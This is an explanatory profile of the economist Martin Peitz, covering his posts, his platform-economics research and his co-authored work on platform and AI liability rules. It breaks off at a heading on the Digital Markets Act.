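# Martin Peitz: career, research and work on AI liability

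## Who is Martin Peitz, and what posts has Peitz held?

Martin Peitz is a professor of economics at the University of Mannheim in Germany. He works on industrial organization, which studies how firms with market power compete and how policy should respond. Much of his research concerns two-sided platforms, which are businesses that serve two groups that each benefit from the other's presence, such as the buyers and sellers on an online marketplace. Peitz has co-written a graduate textbook on industrial organization and has advised competition authorities and regulators in Europe and elsewhere.

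Readers who follow AI policy are more likely to know Peitz from *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (2021), a report on who should pay when an AI system injures someone. Peitz wrote it with two legal scholars, Miriam Buiten of the University of St.Gallen and Alexandre de Streel of the University of Namur. In 2022, the three reworked it as a discussion paper, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*.

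Both texts compare two legal rules. Under fault-based liability, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, who then claims against the car's owner. Under a fault rule, the pedestrian has to show that the owner was careless, for example by skipping a software update, and that this caused the accident. Under a strict rule, the pedestrian does not have to show that the owner was careless.

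Fault-based liability is the standard rule in EU member states. According to Buiten and colleagues, a claimant must prove the injurer's fault, the damage, and the causal link between them. Since each can be hard to prove, lawmakers and courts have eased the rule for some situations. Sometimes they reverse the burden of proof, so that the owner of a building that has caused damage must show that he took appropriate care. Strict liability goes further, and the usual examples are animals, aircraft, nuclear power plants and motor vehicles. But strict regimes generally limit the kinds of damage covered or cap compensation, so a victim who wants more may have to bring a second claim and prove fault. Economists are interested in how each rule changes the behaviour of the people who make a machine, use it or are near it.

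### From Bonn to Mannheim

Peitz was born in 1967 and studied in Mainz and Bonn. He graduated in economics at Bonn in 1992 and received his doctorate there in 1995 as part of the European Doctoral Program, a joint scheme of several European universities. According to the University of Mannheim's *Prof. Dr. Martin Peitz* page, he then became an assistant professor at the University of Alicante in Spain, where he gained tenure in 1999.

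In 2000 the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public funder of university research, awarded Peitz a Heisenberg fellowship, which he held until 2004. Under its present rules, the DFG gives Heisenberg funding to researchers who qualify for a permanent professorship but do not yet have one. The funding supports their research at an institution of their choice for up to five years while they prepare for a senior post. The traditional German requirement for a chair was the habilitation, a second large piece of research after the doctorate. Peitz had not completed one, according to the DFG's database entry for the fellowship, *Professor Dr. Martin Peitz*, which notes "nicht habilitiert" (without habilitation). The programme accepts equivalent qualifications, which Peitz presumably gained during his years in Alicante.

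Peitz covered a vacant chair at Frankfurt and then at Mannheim, in 2003/04 and again in 2006/07. German universities often ask outside academics to do this for a term or two. According to Competition Policy International's *Martin Peitz* biography, he was also professor of economics at the International University in Germany, a private university in Bruchsal, from 2004 to 2007.

Peitz moved permanently to Mannheim in the autumn of 2007. The university had announced in July, in the press release *Prof. Dr. Martin Peitz nimmt Ruf der Abteilung VWL an* (University of Mannheim, 2007), that Peitz had accepted the economics department's offer. The chair, in applied microeconomics, was new and was funded by the Excellence Initiative, which Germany's federal and state governments had launched in July 2005 to strengthen research at the country's universities and make them more competitive internationally.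 The programme ran until October 2017 and had three funding lines, according to Exzellenzstrategie's *On the History of ExStra*: graduate schools for young researchers, "clusters of excellence" for top-level research, and strategies for developing a university as a whole.

In the same press release, the university introduced Peitz as one of the five best economists under 40 in the German-speaking countries, based on that year's economists' ranking in the business newspaper *Handelsblatt*. In its own list of news about Peitz, the University of Mannheim describes the result more narrowly, as a top-five place among the under-40s "strongest in research" (*forschungsstärksten*). This wording refers to research output, a qualification one wouldn't expect in a press release announcing a new appointment. Peitz later appeared twice in the newspaper's top 20 for economists of all ages.

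Peitz headed the Mannheim economics department from 2010 to 2013. According to the University of Mannheim, he was also dean of the Faculty of Law and Economics, which includes the department. He later coordinated a two-year master's programme in competition and regulation economics, which took its first students in 2017. He has been co-editor of the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* and associate editor of the *Journal of Industrial Economics*. He has also served as director of ENTER, a network of eight European economics departments, including Mannheim's, that cooperate on research and its supervision.

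### MaCCI and the Bonn–Mannheim research centre

Since 2009 Peitz has been a director of the Mannheim Centre for Competition and Innovation (MaCCI). The university's Faculty of Law and Economics runs the centre jointly with ZEW, an economic research institute in the same city. MaCCI began in 2008 as what its founders called a virtual platform, and in January 2012 it became a Leibniz ScienceCampus, a form of partnership between a university and a non-university institute. In 2013, according to MaCCI, it had four directors: two from ZEW, one from the law department, and Peitz from economics.

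The centre's approximately 70 researchers work on digital markets and platforms, mergers, consumer search, competition law enforcement, and innovation. MaCCI aims to bring economists and lawyers together to work on these subjects, and much of its activity consists of conferences and workshops. Jean Tirole of the Toulouse School of Economics and Cani Fernández Vicién, the head of Spain's competition authority, were the keynote speakers at the annual conference in March 2026, and Peitz was on the scientific committee. The next conference is on 11 and 12 March 2027, according to ZEW's *MaCCI Annual Conference 2027* notice.

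Both of Peitz's co-authors on AI liability have ties to Mannheim. Buiten was a junior professor of law and economics at the university before moving to St.Gallen, and de Streel sits on MaCCI's scientific committee, according to their biographies on the web page for CERRE's *EU liability rules for the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). I am only guessing that the three met through these ties, but an economist with no lawyers near his department would have been a less likely partner for them.

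MaCCI still described Peitz as its director in March 2026, when he spoke in Brussels at a European Commission conference on the future of merger control. In July he took part in a competition and regulation conference on the Greek island of Kos. On 27 August, at a MaCCI event, he moderated a conversation between an academic economist and a Commission official about the Commission's new draft merger guidelines.

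Peitz's other large commitment at Mannheim is Collaborative Research Center Transregio 224 (CRC TR 224), which economists at Bonn and Mannheim run jointly. They study equality of opportunity, the regulation of product markets, and financial stability. The DFG has funded the centre since January 2018. It received more than 9 million euros for its first four years, when Peitz was deputy spokesperson and coordinator for the Mannheim side. In November 2025 the DFG approved a third funding period, with around 12 million euros for the four years from January 2026, according to the University of Mannheim's *Third Funding Period for CRC "Economic Perspectives on Societal Challenges"* (2025).

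Sven Rady of Bonn now leads the centre as spokesperson, having taken over from Volker Nocke of Mannheim in January 2026. The two also head the project for its central tasks. The DFG's current record, *TRR 224*, lists Peitz as head of two projects, both with colleagues. One communicates the centre's results to audiences outside universities. The other, project B05, studies platform markets, and its heads include economists and a Mannheim law professor, Jens-Uwe Franck.

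The centre's work on AI liability falls under B05, a project on platform markets. The 2022 discussion paper appeared in the centre's series under that project's number, and in it Buiten and colleagues acknowledge the DFG's support for Peitz through B05. Robots and diagnostic software are an unexpected subject for that project, but the paper fits the rest of Peitz's work, since platform regulation raises a similar question about which of several parties the law should hold responsible.

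### Advising the European Commission

From 2013 to 2016 Peitz belonged to the Economic Advisory Group on Competition Policy, a body of academics that advises the European Commission. The Commission enforces EU competition law and can block mergers and fine companies for running cartels or abusing a dominant position. Its Directorate-General for Competition handles the cases and has a Chief Economist with a team of specialists. According to the Commission's description, quoted in MaCCI's *Volker Nocke and Martin Peitz Nominated Members of the Economic Advisory Group*, the group's main purpose is to help the directorate in "improving the economic reasoning in competition policy analysis".

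Joaquín Almunia, then the commissioner for competition, nominated Peitz and Nocke together. In more recent appointments, such as the one reported in DIW Berlin's *Tomaso Duso appointed to EU Commission's advisory group* (2020), the Chief Economist proposes candidates and the commissioner approves them for three years. The group had 15 members in 2024, according to Frankfurt School's *FS Professor Markus Reisinger appointed member of the European Commission's Economic Advisory* (2024). Membership is thus a mark of standing among specialists in industrial organization. It carries no power over cases and concerns competition policy, so it gave Peitz no formal part in the EU's later legislation on AI liability.

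### CERRE

Peitz's post at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels, led most directly to his AI work. Thirteen organisations founded CERRE in 2010. They included network operators such as Veolia and Belgacom, national regulators, and universities, as Todesco reports in *Bocconi among the founders of CERRE*. The founders wanted to bring together the companies that run energy, telecoms and transport networks and their regulators, and to have academics write the studies. CERRE has since added technology and media to its subjects, and its members are still regulators, companies and university centres, according to its *FAQs* page.

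Members also fund CERRE. Their fees made up 46% of its revenue in 2024, and CERRE names contributions to research projects as its other source of income. Under the terms in its brochure for prospective members, *Shaping policy and regulation for competitive and green democracies* (2026), companies and public institutions can sponsor projects but regulatory agencies cannot. Firms with a stake in regulation therefore help to fund research about it, and CERRE has written rules to deal with this. Sponsors may comment on a draft before publication, and the authors must consider the comments but are free to reject them. A senior academic reviews each study, and each publication must name the organisations that supported it.

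CERRE states in its transparency policy that academics and sponsors communicate only through the centre's staff, but in its brochure it offers members who join a project's steering committee the chance to "engage directly with the academic authors". The two statements may be compatible if the brochure means workshops that the staff organise. Even so, members have a recognised say in which projects the centre takes up and how it frames them, and they seem more likely to influence the research that way than by pressing authors to change their conclusions.

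Vodafone and Google were the supporting members for the 2021 report on AI liability. Google builds AI systems, so it has an interest in how strict the rules for producers are. Buiten and colleagues state that the sponsors are not responsible for the contents. They also thank representatives of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and of three Commission departments for taking part in discussions.

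Peitz was an academic director at CERRE from 2012 to 2016. According to the centre's current description, academic directors vouch for the scientific quality of its work and, with the director general, have the final say on the content of projects. Afterwards he was a research fellow, including when the AI report came out in March 2021. Research fellows are university academics (around 30 at present) who write the centre's studies while keeping their posts elsewhere.

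Peitz is no longer a research fellow at CERRE. The centre's profile page, *Martin Peitz*, describes him as a "Former CERRE Research Fellow". Its web page for the 2021 report uses the same label, although he was still a fellow when he wrote the report. CERRE does not say when the fellowship ended, but it was after March 2021 and quite possibly before the autumn of 2022. The October 2022 discussion paper by Buiten and colleagues lists CERRE as an affiliation for Buiten and de Streel but not for Peitz, though authors do not always list every fellowship. Biographies that still present the fellowship as current, such as ProMarket's *Martin Peitz*, are out of date.

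## What are Peitz's textbook and research about?

Peitz earned these posts through research that is mostly theoretical. He and his co-authors build small mathematical models of a market, work out what firms and customers would do if each acted in its own interest, and then change one rule to see who gains. He has applied this method most often to two-sided platforms, but also to telecommunications, net neutrality and competition law, and later to AI liability.

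### Two books with Paul Belleflamme

Students can learn the method from *Industrial Organization: Markets and Strategies*, which Peitz wrote with Paul Belleflamme, then an economist at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. Cambridge University Press published it in 2010, and the second edition, from 2015, seems to be the latest.

*Industrial Organization*, by Belleflamme and Peitz, is a textbook for advanced undergraduates, graduate students and practitioners who can follow some mathematics. It begins with market power and its sources, such as differences between products or customers' reluctance to switch, then covers pricing, product quality, competition policy, innovation, network goods and intermediaries. Competition policy gets about 150 pages, more than any earlier part, with chapters on cartels, mergers, keeping rivals out, and contracts between manufacturers and retailers.

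Belleflamme and Peitz set out each formal model in detail, sum up its main result in a short "lesson", and add cases from real industries. One of the models, named after the economist Harold Hotelling, recurs in Peitz's research. In it, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, and the customers who live along it dislike walking. The more they dislike walking, the more each shop can charge before its customers go to the other one. Distance can also represent how far a product is from a customer's taste, so the model works for two brands of cereal or two websites.

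Cambridge prints praise for the book from five economists. Jean Tirole, a Nobel laureate and the author of an earlier standard textbook in the field, called it "a must-read for students, researchers and practitioners". Benjamin Hermalin of Berkeley called it the "go-to" book for teaching the subject to advanced students. Publishers choose such endorsements, so the praise is weaker evidence than independent reviews.

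The first edition, *Industrial Organization* (2010), already covered two-sided markets. The final part of the second edition covers intermediaries and how buyers learn whom to trust. In 2021 Belleflamme and Peitz published a whole book on the subject, *The Economics of Platforms: Concepts and Strategy*, which probably grew out of that final part and the work that followed. According to the IDEAS list of Peitz's publications, the two had written a survey, *Platforms and network effects* (2016), and several papers on reviews, ratings and recommendations. In the survey they describe platforms as intermediaries that manage network effects, which arise when the benefit to one user depends on what other users do.

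### Why a platform may charge one side so little

Network effects change how a business should set its prices. Suppose a marketplace has no costs, and 100 − 10p buyers join if it charges them p euros each. If these fees are its only income, it earns p(100 − 10p), which is highest at a price of 5 euros. At that price, 50 buyers join and the marketplace makes 250 euros.

If sellers also pay to reach these buyers, so that each buyer brings in another 4 euros, profit becomes (p + 4)(100 − 10p) and the most profitable price falls to 3 euros. The marketplace gives up 2 euros on each of the original 50 buyers but attracts 20 more, each bringing in 7 euros in total. It makes 490 euros, compared with 450 if it had kept the price at 5.

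This matters for competition law because authorities often compare price with cost to detect predatory pricing, in which a firm drives out a rival with low prices and then raises them. Suppose that serving each buyer in the example costs 8 euros. The best price is then 7 euros, which is below cost, even though the marketplace has no rival to drive out. An authority that looked only at buyers would see a loss on each one and miss the 4 euros from sellers.

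A low price on one side therefore does not by itself show or rule out predation. If the marketplace charged buyers 3 euros in this second case, it would take in 7 euros per buyer, including the sellers' payments, against a cost of 8. An authority would have good reason to ask why it was losing money.

### Who gains when sellers can use several platforms?

Rival platforms make the analysis more complicated because some users join more than one. Economists call this multihoming, and using only one platform singlehoming. For instance, a restaurant might list with two delivery services while each of its customers orders through only one.

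The standard view of such markets goes back to a 2006 article by the economist Mark Armstrong. If buyers singlehome, a seller can reach them only through the platform they have chosen. Each platform can therefore charge sellers a monopoly price, and it spends much of the proceeds on low prices to attract buyers. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Germany's Federal Cartel Office repeated the argument in a 2016 report. The argument seems to imply that multihoming hurts the sellers who do it and helps the buyers who don't.

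*Platform Competition*, a 2018 discussion paper by Belleflamme and Peitz, shows that this doesn't follow. It became their 2019 article in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization*. They place two platforms at the ends of a Hotelling line, with buyers and sellers spread along it. Each platform charges both groups a membership fee. Every buyer on a platform trades with every seller there, and members also get some benefit from the platform itself. They then compare a market in which everyone joins only one platform with a market in which sellers may join both.

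When everyone singlehomes, the fee for sellers is

c + τ − b,

where c is the cost of serving a seller, τ measures how strongly sellers prefer the nearer platform, and b is what a buyer gains from one more seller. The last term works like the discount in the marketplace example: platforms charge sellers less because sellers attract buyers.

Letting sellers multihome can raise or lower the fee they pay. A fall is easiest to explain without network effects. The singlehoming fee is then c + τ, and the multihoming fee is (r + c)/2, where r is the benefit a seller gets from the platform itself. If c is 0, τ is 10 and r is 18, for example, sellers pay 10 when they must choose one platform and 9 when they can join both. Under singlehoming, a platform that cuts its fee has to win sellers from its rival, and each additional seller prefers the rival more strongly. Under multihoming, it only has to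 persuade sellers that joining is worth the fee, so the same cut attracts more of them and the platform has more reason to make it.

With network effects, buyers' and sellers' fees always move in opposite directions. Buyers who pay more may still gain, since they can trade with more sellers. Belleflamme and Peitz find that buyers, sellers and platforms can all be better off when sellers use more than one platform. They also find that whenever platforms profit from forcing sellers to use only one, buyers lose, and sellers sometimes do too.

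Small differences can change which arrangement the platforms prefer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, buyers and sellers both prefer multihoming. The platforms do too if a seller's benefit from membership itself, minus the cost of serving that seller, is 85, but they would rather impose exclusivity if it is 83.

Belleflamme and Peitz conclude that an authority cannot tell who gains from multihoming without more information about the market. But an authority that cares only about buyers can simply ban exclusivity whenever platforms want to impose it on sellers. That advice depends on the model's assumptions, including that platforms charge for membership rather than for each sale. Firms may also resist openness for a different reason. According to *An introduction to the economics of platform competition* (2020), on Belleflamme's blog IPdigIT, Apple and Google probably had more to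 lose than to gain from opening their voice assistants, which they used as a selling point for their phones.

### Why two identical platforms can both survive

Belleflamme and Peitz assume that users see the two platforms as different, which keeps both in business. If the platforms were identical, one would expect everybody to gather on one of them, since buyers and sellers follow each other. Yet many countries have two large property websites that do much the same thing.

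In *Segmentation versus Agglomeration*, Karle, Peitz and Reisinger (2019) explain this through competition between the sellers. The *Journal of Political Economy*, a leading economics journal, published the article in 2020. Heiko Karle and Markus Reisinger both work at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management.

In their basic model, two identical platforms charge sellers a listing fee and let buyers in free. Each product category has two sellers, and each buyer and seller joins only one platform. If both sellers in a category list on the same platform, they compete for all the buyers. If they split up, each has a monopoly over half the buyers. Sellers therefore prefer to split up when competing would reduce their profit per buyer by more than half.

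Suppose, as an illustration, that a seller without a rival earns 10 euros per potential buyer, and that there is one buyer for each category on average. The outcome depends on what a seller earns when it has to compete:

| Profit when competing | Profit when apart, before fees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 euros | 5 euros | Everyone gathers on one platform, and fees fall to zero |
| 4 euros | 5 euros | Platforms vary their fees unpredictably, and either outcome can occur |
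| 2 euros | 5 euros | Sellers split up, and each platform charges 5 euros |

In the last case the platforms take the sellers' entire profit, and neither platform gains by undercutting the other. To bring two competing sellers together, a platform would have to charge each less than 2 euros. It would then earn just under 4 euros per category, less than the 5 it already earns from one seller. In the middle case undercutting would bring in almost 8 euros, so high fees do not last.

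Karle and colleagues find that fees are high when two platforms share the market and fall to zero when one has all the users, because the other could still take its place. Economists usually expect prices to be high when one firm dominates. Buyers are worse off when the two platforms split the market, since they see fewer offers and may pay monopoly prices.

The result still holds under some changes to the assumptions. If sellers may list on both platforms, the first and last cases stay the same, but fees may drop to zero in the middle case. Contracts that forbid sellers from using a rival platform can therefore keep the market divided, and Karle and colleagues regard them as harmful. Belleflamme and Peitz also found that exclusivity is bad for buyers, though the number of active platforms never changed in their model.

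To show that such markets exist, Karle and colleagues searched for single-family houses on Germany's two leading property portals, Immobilienscout24 and Immowelt, in 125 cities. Both portals were active in every city. On average, 49% of the houses were only on Immobilienscout24, 35% only on Immowelt, and 16% on both. The researchers rightly present this as motivation and not as a test of the theory, because a homeowner who wanted to avoid a second fee would also list on one portal. The portals are also not obviously identical, since Immobilienscout24 charged about 70 euros for a basic two-week listing and Immowelt about 45.

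### When platforms recommend products

Platforms also influence which products people buy. For example, Amazon decides which seller gets the "buy" button, and a voice assistant may suggest only one product. Peitz has written several papers on such recommendations with Anton Sobolev, also of Mannheim.

In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) study a monopolist that sells an experience good, which customers can judge only after using it. "Flexible" consumers know what the product is worth to them. "Picky" consumers don't know whether it will suit them, but the firm does, and it can recommend the product to them individually. The firm cannot charge the two groups different prices within the same sales channel. Consumers know the price and how often the firm recommends the product to people it won't suit.

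A hypothetical example shows why the firm might do that. The product costs 75 euros to supply. Of 100 consumers, 70 are flexible and value it at 90 euros. The other 30 are picky. The product suits 15 of them, who value it at 110 euros, while the other 15 value it at 30 euros.

If the firm charges 90 euros and makes only honest recommendations, it sells 85 units and earns 1,275 euros. But the picky buyers would have paid up to 110 euros, so the firm can make its recommendations less reliable and still sell to them. It does this by also recommending the product to five people it doesn't suit. A recommendation now means a three-in-four chance of a good match, so picky buyers still buy because the product is worth 90 euros to them on average. Profit rises to 1,350 euros, but five customers have paid 90 euros for something worth 30 euros to them, and society loses 45 euros on each of those sales.

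With these numbers, a ban on inflated recommendations works, but Peitz and Sobolev show that it can also backfire, because the firm has another way to profit from differences between consumers. It can charge 110 euros where it gives recommendations and sell to flexible consumers at a lower price through a less convenient channel, such as its own website.

Suppose that this inconvenience costs each consumer 10 euros, and that 54 of the 100 consumers are picky. Without a ban, the firm inflates its recommendations and nine people buy a product that doesn't suit them, which wastes 405 euros. Under a ban, the firm makes more profit by separating the two groups. The 46 flexible consumers then use the worse channel, which wastes 460 euros.

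Peitz and Sobolev prove their result on the ban for a marketplace that makes recommendations on behalf of a separate seller and takes a share of the seller's profit. Even a limit on that share may not prevent the ban from backfiring. A regulator could reach the best outcome by making the recommendation rule depend on the seller's prices, but few regulators know enough about costs and consumers' tastes to design such a rule.

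The marketplace in this model sells no products of its own. Rules against self-preferencing, where a platform ranks its own goods above those of others, would therefore not prevent this kind of steering.

More competition may not fix biased recommendations either. In *Recommendation Power and Competition*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) model two firms that each sell one product and compete in both prices and recommendations. Under some conditions both firms bias their recommendations, although neither would if their products were less alike or if one of the products left the market. An authority that sees biased recommendations therefore cannot assume that a lack of rivals caused the bias or that a new rival would reduce it.

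### Loss aversion and advertising

The consumers in these models weigh gains and losses equally, but Peitz has also studied loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A loss-averse shopper who expects to pay 20 euros and finds a price of 25 minds the extra 5 euros more than he would have enjoyed saving 5. Firms that set prices for such shoppers have to consider what the shoppers expected to pay. With Karle and Dirk Engelmann, Peitz also studied loss aversion in education in *Student performance and loss aversion* (*Scandinavian Journal of Economics*, 2022).

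Media funded by advertising are also two-sided platforms, serving readers and advertisers, but many readers find the advertisements a nuisance. Simon Anderson of the University of Virginia and Peitz have studied such media for more than a decade. Anderson and Peitz (2019) model media outlets that differ in popularity and link the gains of advertisers, outlets and consumers through a single summary measure. They called the published version *Media see-saws* because a change that benefits one group can hurt another. With Reisinger, Peitz surveyed online media in *The Economics of Internet Media*, including advertising targeted at individual users and sites that collect other people's content.

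In *Advertiser Competition and Gatekeeping in Ad-Funded Media*, Peitz, Sobolev and Wegener (2026) also consider competition between advertisers. Consumers in their model visit several websites, and an advertiser may want to keep a rival's ads off some or all of these sites so that fewer people learn of the competing product. A gatekeeper, such as the maker of an ad blocker, can cut websites off from part of their audience. Peitz and his co-authors work out the prices that advertisers, websites and the gatekeeper would set, and how the gatekeeper's presence changes advertisers' decisions to shut out their rivals.

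## How did Peitz come to write on digital regulation and platform liability?

Peitz's first work on regulation was about telecommunications. EconPapers' *Details about Martin Peitz* lists a 2002 paper on how regulators should set prices in newly competitive phone markets, followed by a book and many articles on rivals' access to the former monopolies' networks.

An incumbent typically owned the only wires into people's homes. Competitors could rarely afford to lay a second set, so regulators made the incumbent lease its lines and capped the rent. A low rent attracts competitors and brings down phone bills, but the incumbent then earns less from upgrading its network, and competitors have little reason to build their own. The problem is worse for new networks such as fibre, which nobody will build without expecting a return. Peitz wrote about network investment again in several articles between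 2011 and 2014. Two of his 2005 articles concern asymmetric regulation, which sets different rules for incumbents and newcomers. He returned to that idea when he wrote about small platforms.

In 2016 Peitz, Shane Greenstein and Tommaso Valletti published *Net Neutrality: A Fast Lane to Understanding the Trade-Offs* in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Under net neutrality, an internet provider must treat all traffic alike, and in some versions it may not charge websites for delivering their content. If providers could sell priority, video calls could go ahead of traffic that can wait, and the fees could help pay for more capacity. But websites would keep less of what they earn and might invest less in content, and a provider could slow services that compete with its own. An internet provider is a two-sided platform that serves subscribers and websites, so this debate is partly about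 which side should pay.

Peitz also wrote about digital piracy from 2003, and in 2016 and 2017 he published papers in German on search engines and a regulatory framework for digital platforms. He doesn't explain in his work on liability why he took up that subject. Perhaps his earlier research led him to it, since he had long studied what the law should demand of a company that others need to reach their customers.

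### How the three authors came together

Peitz's first work on liability with Buiten and de Streel was CERRE's *Liability of online hosting platforms* (2018). A hosting platform, such as YouTube or eBay, is an online service that stores and shows material supplied by its users. Peitz was a colleague of de Streel at CERRE, where de Streel was then a joint academic director, and of Buiten at Mannheim, where Buiten was a junior professor from 2017 to 2019, according to the university library's record of the report. Peitz probably brought the two together, if they had not already met through MaCCI.

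Google, Microsoft, Orange, Snap and Vodafone paid for the study. Google and Snap had an obvious interest in the answer because their services carry users' videos and messages. CERRE states that the authors worked in complete academic independence. In March 2019 the three turned the study into a discussion paper, which the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* published in 2020. In the discussion paper they name CERRE and the DFG as supporters, but not the five companies.

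### What the e-Commerce Directive exempts

Suppose a trader sells fake designer shoes on an online marketplace. The trader is liable to the brand's owner, but may be anonymous or live on another continent, so the owner would rather sue the marketplace. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protects the marketplace as long as it does not know about the fakes. Once it finds out, it must remove them quickly or lose the protection. Lawyers call this notice and takedown. The directive also forbids member states to make platforms monitor everything they host.

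If a platform loses the exemption, national law decides whether it has to pay. The EU's Court of Justice has also limited the exemption to services that are passive and neutral, a test that has become harder to apply as platforms do more. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2019), in *Rethinking Liability Rules for Online Hosting Platforms*, give the example of Amazon, which says it is not liable for counterfeits because it is not the seller. They question whether that is right when Amazon has stored and shipped the product and processed the payment.

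### Why platforms monitor too little

Buiten and colleagues look for the rule that minimises the total cost of harm, detection and removal. They do not try to eliminate illegal material, because finding the last few items would cost more than the harm those items do.

Platforms have some reason to act even when they face no liability. Fraud drives away customers, and advertisers do not want to appear beside violent videos. A platform may also clean up its site to persuade lawmakers that they need not intervene. But a company that develops a good filter can also give lawmakers a reason to make filtering compulsory.

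These incentives are too weak when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose screening would cost a marketplace 100,000 euros a year and prevent 150,000 euros of harm, of which 60,000 euros would fall on the marketplace through lost business and the rest on brand owners. The marketplace would save money by not screening, but society would lose 50,000 euros. If the marketplace had to compensate the brand owners whenever it failed to screen, it would face the full 150,000 euros and would choose to screen. User complaints won't always solve the problem. When someone buys an endangered animal online, both buyer and seller are happy with the deal, so neither will report it.

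Another problem is unequal information, as when a buyer cannot tell an honest seller from a fraud. Buiten and colleagues think that, on the whole, extending liability is less urgent for this kind of harm. Platforms grew partly because they made strangers trust each other, through ratings and the threat of expulsion, which Peitz had studied with Belleflamme. A platform that takes a share of each sale loses money when buyers stop trusting sellers. But one that charges sellers only a fixed listing fee has less reason to protect that trust, and platforms may also neglect users who are bad at judging offers.

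### Small platforms and wrongful removals

Strict monitoring duties could also protect the largest platforms from competition. Detection software is expensive to develop but cheap to run on each additional item. If it costs a million euros to develop, a site with 100 million listings pays one cent per listing, while a newcomer with a million listings pays one euro. The software may also become more accurate with more data. A newcomer without the software has to check items by hand. Size is less of an advantage in handling complaints, because a larger platform receives more of them and saves little on each.

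Buiten and colleagues therefore suggest that small platforms might be exempted from some monitoring duties. They would still apply a rule to all platforms if it cost little and prevented a lot of harm. They also note that an exemption could damage a start-up's reputation, presumably because users would trust it less.

Liability can also make platforms remove too much. If a platform is liable for each illegal item it misses but not for deleting legal ones, it will delete whatever looks doubtful. According to research the three cite, copyright complaints already have this effect: media companies send notices in bulk, and independent artists then have to ask for their work back. In the 2018 study, the three suggested that a penalty for systematic over-removal might be appropriate. In the article, they propose that a platform should, where practical, tell the user before removing something and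 consider the reply. It could skip this step for obvious and serious crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

### Sharing the responsibility

On online platforms, the person who can spot illegal material often cannot remove it. A shoe company recognises a fake at once, but only the marketplace can take down the listing. So it doesn't work well to ask, as an economist would in a simple accident case, which party could have prevented the harm at lower cost. Buiten and colleagues conclude that platforms should have to give others the means to help, such as simple complaint forms and, where useful, ratings.

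How much more a platform should do depends on the harm. In their slides for the report's launch, de Streel, Buiten and Peitz compared three groups of material:

| Material | What others can do | Need for a duty on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement to terrorism, child sexual abuse, illegal hate speech | Victims can do little | Strong |
| Infringements of copyright and other intellectual property | Rights holders can notify the platform | Moderate, if notice and takedown works |
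| Illegal commercial practices | Buyers can complain and use consumer law | Moderate to strong |

Peitz and his co-authors would have chosen a negligence rule, a form of fault-based liability, if they could have started from scratch. They rejected strict liability because it would make platforms police the internet more than a society that values free speech might want. But they doubted that member states would agree on a common rule, since liability is central to each national legal system, and they thought the existing system was not fundamentally flawed. So they recommended keeping the liability exemption, but only for platforms with an effective system for finding and removing illegal material.

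They also wanted a "good Samaritan" clause to protect platforms that voluntarily look for illegal material. Without one, a platform may be safer not looking. If its software checks a video and wrongly passes it as legal, a court might decide that the platform knew about the video and failed to remove it, whereas a platform that never checked could plead ignorance. Under the clause, a platform would not be worse off for having searched. They accept that some platforms would then find illegal items and leave them up, but consider this better than no search at all. The European Commission believed that the directive already allowed such searches, so the clause would mainly have given platforms certainty.

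### Nordemann's objection and the Digital Services Act

At the launch, the copyright lawyer Jan Bernd Nordemann of Humboldt University agreed that duties should be flexible and that strict liability was wrong. But he asked where the existing exemption had led to unbearable results, and wanted the EU to leave it alone. He thought the real gap was in the national rules that make platforms liable in the first place, which differ greatly, and that the EU should harmonise them. He also wanted platforms to keep clear infringements from reappearing and to prevent similar ones, as German courts had required for more than a decade.

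Buiten and colleagues cite Nordemann's case for common liability rules and see its appeal, but they argue that such rules are probably out of reach politically and that a well-designed exemption can have much the same effect. The first point has held up well, as the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the exemption and the ban on general monitoring almost unchanged and left it to national law to decide when a platform that loses the exemption must pay.

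The Act also contains much of what the three had proposed. Platforms must offer easy ways to report illegal material, give reasons when they remove something, and let users challenge the decision, including before an out-of-court body. Small companies are exempt from many of these duties. The Commission had already recommended many of the same measures in 2017 and 2018, as the three acknowledge, so the similarities don't show that lawmakers followed their report.

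The Act differs from the proposal in two important ways. De Streel and colleagues wanted platforms to earn the exemption by providing a good system, and expressly did not propose to make the system compulsory. The Act makes it compulsory and fines companies that fail to provide it, but they don't lose the exemption for that failure in itself. The Act's good Samaritan clause is also narrower. A platform doesn't lose the exemption merely because it searches for illegal material, but it must act on any it finds. De Streel and colleagues had wanted to spare platforms penalties for illegal material that they found voluntarily and failed to remove, which would have given them more encouragement to search.

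The three next wrote about AI liability in a 2021 report for CERRE. Meanwhile, Peitz worked on competition law for large platforms, mostly with Jens-Uwe Franck, a law professor at Mannheim.

### Germany's section 19a

In January 2021 Germany added section 19a to its Competition Act, which lets the Federal Cartel Office declare that a firm has "paramount significance for competition across markets", a status that lasts five years. The office can then ban the firm from seven kinds of conduct, such as favouring its own products or making it hard for users to take their data elsewhere. The firm has to prove that its conduct is justified, whereas normally the office has to weigh a practice's good and bad effects itself.

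Franck and Peitz (2021), in *Digital Platforms and the New 19a Tool in the German Competition Act*, welcome this reversal because a large platform knows far more about its business than the office does. But they warn the office against treating the seven categories as outright bans. For example, a search engine that lists a free article above a similar one behind a paywall may annoy publishers but helps readers. They also criticise the legislature for not saying what should happen when a practice hurts the businesses on a platform and benefits its consumers, as often happens on two-sided platforms.

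Franck and Peitz object most strongly to the appeals procedure. Firms usually challenge the office's decisions before a specialised court in Düsseldorf and can then go to the Federal Court of Justice, but in section 19a cases they must go straight to the Federal Court. The legislature argued that digital markets move too fast for two rounds of appeal, and pointed to a case in which Facebook had held up an order for almost two years. Franck and Peitz reply that the Düsseldorf judges' experience would be valuable in these difficult cases, and that the same reform made it easier for the office to impose temporary measures. They concede that those measures had not yet been shown to work, so the legislature had the stronger argument on speed in 2021.

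### The Digital Markets Act

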